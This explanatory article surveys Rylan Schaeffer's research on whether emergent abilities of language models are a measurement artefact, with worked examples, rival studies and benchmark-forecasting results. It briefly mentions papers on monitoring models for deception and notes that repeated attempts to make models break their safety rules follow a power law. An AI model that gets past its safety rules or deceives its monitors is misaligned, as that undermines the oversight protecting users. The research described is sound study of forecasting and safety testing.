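# Rylan Schaeffer on whether the emergent abilities of language models are a measurement mirage

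## The 2023 argument that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

Rylan Schaeffer is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, where he works with Sanmi Koyejo on how to measure and forecast what AI models can do. By 2022 several groups had reported that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. Small and medium-sized models failed at a task almost completely, and then a larger one managed it. This mattered for AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. Schaeffer's best-known claim, made in 2023 with Koyejo and their Stanford colleague Brando Miranda, is that these jumps come largely from how researchers score the models' answers. They argued that the improvement looks gradual when the same answers are scored differently. Schaeffer has since worked on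 why scores on standard tests are so hard to forecast, and on whether models trained on AI-generated text must get worse.

Schaeffer came to language models from computational neuroscience, which studies brains with mathematical models. Before his doctorate he took a master's degree at Harvard, worked as a data scientist at Uber and did research at MIT, according to his biography at Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. The earliest entry in *Publications*, on his website, is a 2020 paper on how neural networks solve a task designed for mice, and the list has no papers on language models before 2023. Koyejo's laboratory, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, also lists stints at Google DeepMind, Meta and University College London. He was still a graduate student at Stanford as of May 2026, going by *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), a Stanford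 HAI news article on a paper he co-wrote.

### An earlier case: grid cells

The 2023 argument had a forerunner in neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that each fire whenever the animal reaches a corner of an imaginary triangular lattice on the ground. Several papers had reported that artificial neural networks develop similar units on their own when trained on path integration, the task of working out one's position from one's own movements. If so, path integration might be the problem that the brain's grid-cell circuit solves.

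In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to see how often units resembling grid cells appear in networks that learn to track position. They varied the architecture, the training method and the form in which a network had to report its position. Most of the networks learned to track position well. Fewer than 10% of those had grid-like units, even though the team counted a network as a success if a single unit passed the threshold. Such units appeared only when the output target was a particular curve, called a difference of softmaxes. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in a summary that a curve 12 cm wide worked well, but grid-like units appeared much less often at 11 or 13 cm. Some of the earlier papers described one target function in the text and used another in the code. When the team made the targets more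 like real place cells (the neurons that receive the grid cells' signals), the networks tracked position just as well but the grid-like units disappeared. Schaeffer and his co-authors concluded that the grid cells came far more from the programmers' choices than from the task.

### Loss, scaling laws and the claim of emergence

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. A lower loss is better. The loss on a token is 2.3 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and zero if it gave 1.

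Loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula, often a power law, for how the loss or a score changes with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same fraction.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of cases in which performance on a task stayed near chance up to some model size and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and inferred that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of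 magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam of 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, only Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, scored above chance, and even the largest GPT-3 model did not.

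Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. From this literature they took two defining features of emergence, which are sharpness, where an ability goes from absent to present seemingly at once, and unpredictability, where nobody can foresee the model size at which this happens. They question emergence in this sense. A slow, predictable climb from failure to success might still fit Wei and colleagues' one-line definition, so part of the dispute depends on which definition is used.

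Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact string match, which gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, could make steady gains on long answers look like a sudden jump. They measured the cross-entropy loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, and found that it improved even among small models whose task scores stayed flat. But they thought that metrics without partial credit were at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the warning into a quantitative model, extended it to classification and tested it.

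### How steady progress can look like a jump

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N, and suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only for illustration. What they need is that the loss falls smoothly and predictably. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token, one can turn it around to get the chance that the model gets a single token right:

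p = exp(−loss).

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose a task has an answer L tokens long and is scored by exact string match, which the paper also calls accuracy when the task is arithmetic. Every token must be correct, so if success on each token is independent of the others, the expected score is about p^L.

The researcher could instead use token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is about L(1 − p). (The true figure is a little higher, because outputs that are too long or too short add to it.) For an answer of five tokens the two metrics come out like this:

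| Chance p that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact string match, p^5 | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

From the first row to the second, p rises by 0.30 and the exact-match score by about the same. From the second to the third, p rises by only 0.15 but the exact-match score rises by 0.45. Edit distance falls in proportion to the gain in p both times. If α is −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the models in the second and third rows have about 10 and 180 times as many parameters as the model in the first. A model a tenth the size of the first would have a p of 0.11 and an exact-match score of 0.00002. On a graph of these four exact-match scores against model size, with size on the usual logarithmic axis, the line is flat at first and then rises steeply.

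The ability also seems to appear at a larger model size when the answer is longer. A model reaches an exact-match score of 0.5 on a one-token answer when its per-token accuracy, p, is 0.5, but on a five-token answer it needs a p of about 0.87.

Small test sets make the effect worse. At p = 0.5 the true exact-match score is about 0.03, but with twenty questions the lowest possible score above zero is 0.05, and the chance that the model gets all twenty wrong is about 53%. So roughly half the time the researcher records a zero and concludes that the model cannot do the task. At p = 0.3 the true score is 0.0024, and the model would score zero even on a thousand questions about one time in eleven. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. They add that research groups train few very large models, and with no sizes in between, a steep but continuous rise looks like a leap.

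Classification needs a slightly different explanation, because the answer may be a single token, which leaves no per-token errors to compound through p^L. BIG-Bench's usual metric for such tasks, multiple choice grade, gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The same change only lowers the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, from 0.26 to 0.24 in its simple two-option form. This part of the argument seems weaker than the part about long answers, because a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if many of them cross the scoring threshold at about the same model size.

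The mathematical model also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. When a language model adds two numbers, for instance, a forgotten carry can make two digits wrong. When errors cluster, the exact-match score lies between p^L and p, and the curve is less steep than the formula implies. Schaeffer and colleagues also treat the chance of error as the same at every position, which they say is empirically wrong too, and they describe one step in their appendix as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They defend the model on the grounds that its curves look like the published ones. That is reasonable for a model meant to show that a mechanism could produce such curves, but experiments are needed to show whether it did so in the reported cases.

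### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

The most direct test used the GPT-3 family, because anyone could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had the models multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. When the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance instead, performance improved steadily with size.

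They also went back to accuracy and generated more test questions, so that they could distinguish a very low score from zero. Every model in the family scored above chance, which meant that even the small models had some of the ability. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

This second result is stronger evidence than the rescoring. One can object that edit distance gives credit for something other than doing sums, but this result uses the same strict metric under which people had reported the jump, and the scores that had appeared to be zero are small positive numbers. Still, there are only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Four points can show that performance rises with each increase in size, but they are weak evidence that someone could have predicted the largest model's performance from the three smaller ones.

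### Where the jumps appear in BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query other companies' models in this way, so they used published results for those. They reasoned that if an ability really does appear suddenly in a family of models, it should do so under any reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, jumps should appear mostly under a few nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

To find candidate abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues measured suddenness with a score borrowed from the BIG-Bench project. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) credits that project with two early indicators of emergent behaviour, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". The borrowed score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step). If five models of increasing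 size score 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the gap is 0.50, the typical step is 0.01, and the emergence score is 50. If the same rise came in four equal steps, the score would be 4.

Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure. The score only suggests emergence, so the team also used a list of cases that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. Those cases fell under 4 metrics, and 2 of these, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

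The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because most jumps would then fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so a real jump could have appeared under other metrics too, but jumps generally did not.

Schaeffer and colleagues then compared metrics directly on LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They picked tasks on which LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly under multiple choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, although Schaeffer's later work found the Brier score harder to forecast from scale than this result suggests. The LaMDA test does address the objection Wei and colleagues had raised about classification tasks, since the tasks don't require long answers.

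### Making jumps on purpose

If metrics can create emergent abilities, researchers should be able to produce some deliberately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities.

The simplest case used small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their accuracy on single digits rises smoothly as the networks grow, but the improvement looks sudden when success is redefined, as the team did, as getting every digit in a set right. For a set of ten, a network that is right 70% of the time on single digits scores 0.03, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.35, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 0.90. The independence assumption is sound here, unlike in language, because the digits in a set are separate test items.

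They did something similar with transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on one image rose gradually, while accuracy on several images at once seemed to jump suddenly. A third experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team also invented a metric that measures the share of images whose error falls below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

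All this shows only that a metric is enough to produce such a curve. Evidence that the metric did produce any particular curve in GPT-3 or PaLM has to come from the rescored arithmetic and the LaMDA comparison.

### Counting the chances for a false alarm

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some where performance jumps by chance. They count at least 220 BIG-Bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and give the total as around a million combinations. These figures actually multiply to about 88,000, which is probably still too high because it assumes that every task uses every metric. The argument still holds with the smaller number. If one combination in a thousand jumped by chance, 88,000 combinations would yield 88 spurious emergent abilities. But the paper doesn't estimate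 how often chance produces a jump, so the argument is a reason to check the reported cases and does not by itself show that any of them are spurious.

### What the paper leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They write that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and that they should not be read as saying that "large language models cannot display emergent abilities". They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the model families in which Wei and colleagues had found jumps.

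Schaeffer and colleagues also allow for other explanations. Caballero and colleagues had proposed that scaling curves have breaks, where one power law gives way to another, in which case some jumps would be real. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that such breaks might explain some emergent abilities and the choice of metric others. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, so a task that needs several chunks becomes possible only once a model is large enough to have them all.

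Schaeffer and his co-authors say that continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers a strict metric should collect enough test data to detect small scores. They concede that the best metric depends on what people want from a model. They also concede that human judgement may itself have a threshold, though they knew of no study that had measured whether it does. Asked about the work in Imbue's podcast interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), Schaeffer said "the jury is definitely still out" on whether models can have emergent abilities, adding that maybe they can.

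## Objections to the argument and what it means for AI risk, 2023 to 2026

### Partial credit for a wrong sum

Jason Wei did not dispute that some jumps turn into smooth curves under another metric, but he thought the other metric often measures the wrong thing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he gave the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Koyejo defended partial credit in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, February 2024) as a way to measure how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

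Wei is right if the aim is to decide whether to trust a model with arithmetic. But Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether a jump in the score reflects a jump in the model's ability, and the fact that smaller models were already getting more digits right helps answer that. The two sides are closer on forecasting. Wei wrote that a smoothly improving metric would matter a lot if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any metric did so. In 2022 he and his co-authors had measured a steady improvement in loss, but it had not let them predict when the scores would rise.

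Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, produced some evidence of this kind while keeping pass-or-fail scoring. They shared Wei's objection to swapping metrics, but agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that many zero scores come from too few measurements. So they let each model try a question up to 100,000 times, stopping after one or two passes, and divided the passes by the attempts. A model that needs 50,000 attempts to pass once scores 0.00002 instead of zero.

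Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on computer code and the other on code and general text. To the scores of the models up to 1.5 billion parameters they fitted the curve

score = exp(−c/N^α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants.

This has the same shape as the exact-match formula in the mirage paper. They then predicted the largest model's score by fitting each test question separately. For questions that the small models almost never passed, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

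| Task | Training data | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming problems) | Code | 0.05987 | 0.05990 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 0.04402 | 0.04279 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.00352 | 0.00346 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.003112 | 0.002608 | +19% |

Researchers had cited the Emoji Movie task as an emergent ability, so even a 19% error is a good result for a score that a normal test would have recorded as zero. But the 0.05% figure is the best of the four, and a single curve fitted to the average score on the same task was 9% too high. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, whereas Google's PaLM models grew roughly eightfold from one size to the next.

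### Knowing in advance which scores will jump

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford team had not explained how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. She said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer the "which" question with strict metrics, especially when answers are long or test sets are small. They say much less about "when". A researcher can use their formula to calculate the exact-match score from the model's chance of getting each token right on that task, but scaling laws describe the average loss on general text. The loss on a particular exam's answers may fall at a different rate, or may not fall smoothly. Li's objection therefore seems correct about the 2023 paper, and Hu and colleagues answer it only for the tasks where their curve fits.

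Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual rule from a few examples in the prompt. On five of these, scores grew faster with model size than the curve allows, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to classify the growth.

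Compounding errors do not explain the five tasks. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task has several steps, and success on each step follows their curve, then success on the whole task grows no faster than the curve, because the hardest step ends up limiting the model. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task, and that one of them starts out worse but improves faster with size and eventually takes over. A curve with two circuits fitted the data better, but it also has more adjustable constants, each task had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. If they are right, a curve fitted to small models describes only the circuit that matters at that size, and forecasters cannot use it to predict the performance of the circuit that will matter later.

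Other researchers have tried to forecast an ability from correlated scores on simpler tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2024) found emergent abilities harder to predict this way than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities "even when you have one-step predictions or use continuous metrics". If so, neither compounding errors nor a scoring threshold can fully explain them. Wei pointed to two tasks in the 2022 paper. On one, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. On the other, several metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size.

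Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran a much larger test. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and 28 smaller ones on less text. All the models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese. They then compared the models' scores on 12 test sets with their pretraining loss (the loss on their training text) instead of their size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

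Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the test sets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on them.

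MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice exams, so errors do not compound over a long answer. Du and colleagues also rescored both exams by the probability the model gave the correct option, which is a continuous metric, and found the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this means little. For a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all four, and lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that puts 0.25 on every option gets 0.75, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can do so, and the models in the study got there only after the loss had passed the threshold.

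Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. Du and colleagues worked out what blind guessing would score on the four tasks in that comparison, and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model did better. To do this, they had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores. If that assumption is right, the LaMDA comparison is much weaker evidence for the mirage paper's argument than it first seems.

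Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually rather than jump once the loss is below 2.2. But a researcher whose models all had a higher loss would have seen only chance-level results on MMLU and could not have forecast from them where the improvement would start. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to models with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or different training text. For the mathematical word problems, the team reported only exact match, so compounding errors may still explain that part of the result.

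### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects whether an ability appears suddenly as models grow. They trained 200 small transformers at each size, where researchers usually train only one, and varied the "seed" that sets the random numbers from which training starts. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve as the models grew and others gave a sudden jump.

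The share of successful models rose gradually, even at sizes where the most common result jumped. The one real step came at three layers, when successful models abruptly began to appear, but most seeds succeeded only in larger networks. Successful and unsuccessful models still formed two groups under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train hundreds of large models, so they used two already trained ones, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. They reset the final layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its copies did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's copies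 all scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's copies also split into two groups when measured by their loss on the questions.

The format failure suggests that jumps on MMLU may hide a gradual gain in knowledge, which shows in the score only once the model can use the format. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues saw steady improvement on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format.

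Random variation may also explain a pattern that had impressed Wei, in which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Exact-match scoring cannot produce this pattern by itself if the chance of a correct answer rises steadily with model size. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size where average accuracy fell because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

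The evidence comes from toy networks and partly reset small models, so nobody has shown that the largest language models vary like this. If they do, a forecaster can at best give the probability that the next model will have an ability.

### Accounts in which some jumps are real

Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out real jumps, such as those that Ethan Caballero and colleagues' broken power laws would produce. Suppose a model's error falls by 5% with every tenfold increase in size up to 10 billion parameters, and by 60% with every tenfold increase after that. Someone who has tested only models below 10 billion parameters would expect an increase from 10 billion to 100 billion to reduce the error by only 5%.

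Eric Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. If they are right, some jumps in ability would also be real. The loss on ordinary text would still fall smoothly, because it averages over a huge number of quanta, and different quanta appear at different network sizes.

In principle, the loss on the task's answers can distinguish these theories. It should fall smoothly if the metric alone creates the jump, bend if the power law breaks, and drop in steps if the task depends on a few quanta. The Qwen experiment looks most like quanta, because the loss on MMLU formed two clusters across copies of the model, while the loss on the training text varied little and formed one. The threshold that Du and colleagues found would fit either a break or quanta.

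Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how both sides use the word "emergent". In physics and biology, they argue, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the system that still predicts what the system will do, and it need not appear suddenly. Engineers, for example, can describe water by its mass and pressure without following each molecule. By this standard, a benchmark curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, whether or not the curve jumps. Researchers would have to find new, compressed representations inside the network that explain its performance. They cite a promising case from work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on image networks, whose internal features reorganise at the point where the loss peaks.

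That definition is reasonable for a scientist who wants to understand how the models work. It matters less to someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that suddenly became able to do serious harm would be just as dangerous without any such reorganisation.

### Whether people would see a dangerous ability coming

Sudden abilities had become part of the debate about AI risk before the mirage paper came out. A writer who linked to the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* on LessWrong had argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence, but took the paper as strong evidence of surprising jumps. In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause and warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Schaeffer and colleagues also cited the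 worry that larger models might one day gain dangerous capabilities without warning.

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". He also said that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. In the paper, he and his co-authors had limited the claim to "some previously claimed emergent abilities" and had named small test sets as a second cause. The Stanford HAI article, which covered the April 2023 preprint, gives the number of metrics as 29, of which 25 showed no emergence, while the published paper gives 39. The difference hardly affects the argument, because the jumps in the article fall under four metrics, as do the paper's hand-annotated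 cases.

Some readers took more comfort from the paper than its text supports. A letter published by the online school DeepLearning.AI, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, cited it while arguing that people would see dangerous AI "coming from far away and have plenty of time to stop it". Schaeffer had become more cautious by September 2024. He told Imbue the main lesson was that people who want to predict a model's capabilities need to consider how the model improves, how much test data they have and which metric they use, all in combination. He has also published safety research, including papers on monitoring models for deception and on open problems in AI governance, and a 2024 paper showing that image attacks transfer poorly between models.

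The conclusion that "we should be able to see it coming" follows from the mirage paper only if performance improves smoothly under some metric, people can forecast the improvement before they train the model, and the harm also grows gradually. The evidence for smoothness is good for GPT-3's arithmetic and weaker for MMLU. Even a smooth curve may bend where nobody expected, as with the five tasks that Hu and colleagues could not fit with their standard curve.

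Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, though this does not show that abilities appear suddenly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The overestimates came mostly from the leaders of AI companies and were slight.

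Todd had made the same mistake. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and better software around the models. All four have kept working, as he expected, but his figures for what would happen if the trend continued were too low. This is consistent with abilities improving smoothly but faster than people thought. Todd was not scoring curves fitted to per-token probabilities either, so his results do not test the method that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. They do count against the confidence expressed in the 2023 interview, because even if most abilities did improve smoothly, the people with the best forecasting records still failed to predict how soon they would arrive.

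Harm can also come abruptly from an ability that grows smoothly. Wei's point about sums applies here, because some harmful projects succeed only if every step does. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, each model is eight times the size of the last, and the loss per step falls with the exponent of −0.5 used earlier for illustration. Three successive models would do as follows:

| Model size | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
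|---|---|---|
| 1× | 74% | 0.3% |
| 8× | 90% | 12% |
| 64× | 96% | 47% |

A tester who gave the smallest model 100 tries at the whole project would most likely see no successes and might call it harmless, even though scoring the steps separately would show that it was already fairly good at them. Scoring the steps is probably the most useful idea in the mirage paper for safety testers, but it only works if they know which steps the harm requires. It also assumes that success on each step improves smoothly, and the results of Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues suggest that for some abilities it does not.

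## Why benchmark scores are hard to forecast, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Schaeffer and his co-authors recommended continuous metrics for forecasting what a model will be able to do. A little over a year later, he reported that using continuous metrics is not enough for multiple-choice tests.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, ran five families of openly released models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They included checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so they could see how the answer to each question changed as training compute grew. To get from a model's loss to its accuracy, a researcher does the following:

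1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Exponentiate it to get an ordinary probability.
3. Divide that by the total probability of all the listed answers, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Award 1 if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The third step is the first to use the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.04 and the three wrong answers a total of 0.03, with the rest on text that isn't among the options. The correct answer then has 57% of the probability assigned to the options. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.08 and the wrong answers a total of 0.12, which lowers that share to 40% even though the larger model is better at predicting the correct answer.

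The fourth step adds a threshold. In an example from the paper, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four answers. It scores 1 if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, so that each wrong answer gets 0.2, but 0 if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the score tracked training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the answer choices, and even fewer did when the score was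 accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The Brier score, which made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, does not restore the lost predictability. It has no threshold, but it still depends on how the model treats the wrong answers. In the example above, it is 0.48 if the model spreads the remaining 0.6 of the probability evenly over the wrong answers and 0.72 if it puts all of it on one. On the real benchmarks, the Brier score tracked compute about as well as the correct answer's share did, or slightly worse. To be easy to forecast, a metric should therefore be continuous, as the 2023 advice said, and should also ignore the wrong answers. The log-probability of the correct answer meets both conditions, but it can't be used on its own to work out how many questions the model will get right.

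Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if a wrong answer is close to overtaking the correct one. This seems only partly convincing, since an average over a thousand questions can rise steadily even if few of the individual questions do, and the paper measures correlations rather than forecast error. The paper also cites work by Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks.

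Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got more encouraging results from whole benchmarks. They found that a simple power law describes how the logarithm of accuracy changes with the training budget on several popular tests. The power law extrapolated better than the usual method, which predicts the loss and then converts it into a score, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. The simple version holds only if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

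The 2024 paper suggests another method, fitting a separate curve to the probability of each wrong answer on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what an answer would look like. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and his co-authors left open whether anyone could extrapolate such curves.

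### Many attempts at the same problem

When a model has to write out a solution to a mathematics problem or a program, there are no listed wrong answers. Researchers often let the model try several times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In a 2024 paper called *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues found that the average failure rate on a benchmark falls roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. (Strictly, they plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same thing when failures are rare.)

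Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k.

This is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. The team checked it using Brown and colleagues' data, in which the Pythia models, an open family built for research, attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. Failure on each problem did fall exponentially, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

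Benchmark problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose their single-attempt success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model fails all k independent attempts at a problem with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging this over all the problems gives a failure rate of 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts k | Average failure rate, 1/(k + 1) | Failure rate on a problem with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
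| 9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 2 × 10^−46 |

After 99 attempts the model has almost certainly solved any problem with a 10% success rate. About 63% of the remaining failures come from the hardest 1% of problems, where the success rate is below 1%. If the benchmark had no problems that hard, the average failure rate after 999 attempts would be about 4 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1,000.

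Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^−b if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the failure rate. If b is 0.5, more of the problems are nearly impossible, and halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. The same power law appears in data on repeated attempts to get models to break their safety rules.

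The theorem also suggests a way to forecast with less compute. Forecasters usually measure the success rate at several values of k and fit a straight line on a log-log plot. Schaeffer and his co-authors instead fit a distribution to the success rates on single attempts and calculate the curve from that. If the model has tried each problem 1,000 times, they can't tell a success rate of 0.0005 from one of 0.00001, but they know how many problems had no successes. They choose the distribution so that it puts the right share of problems in the range too low to measure. This partly remedies the lack of resolution criticized in the mirage paper.

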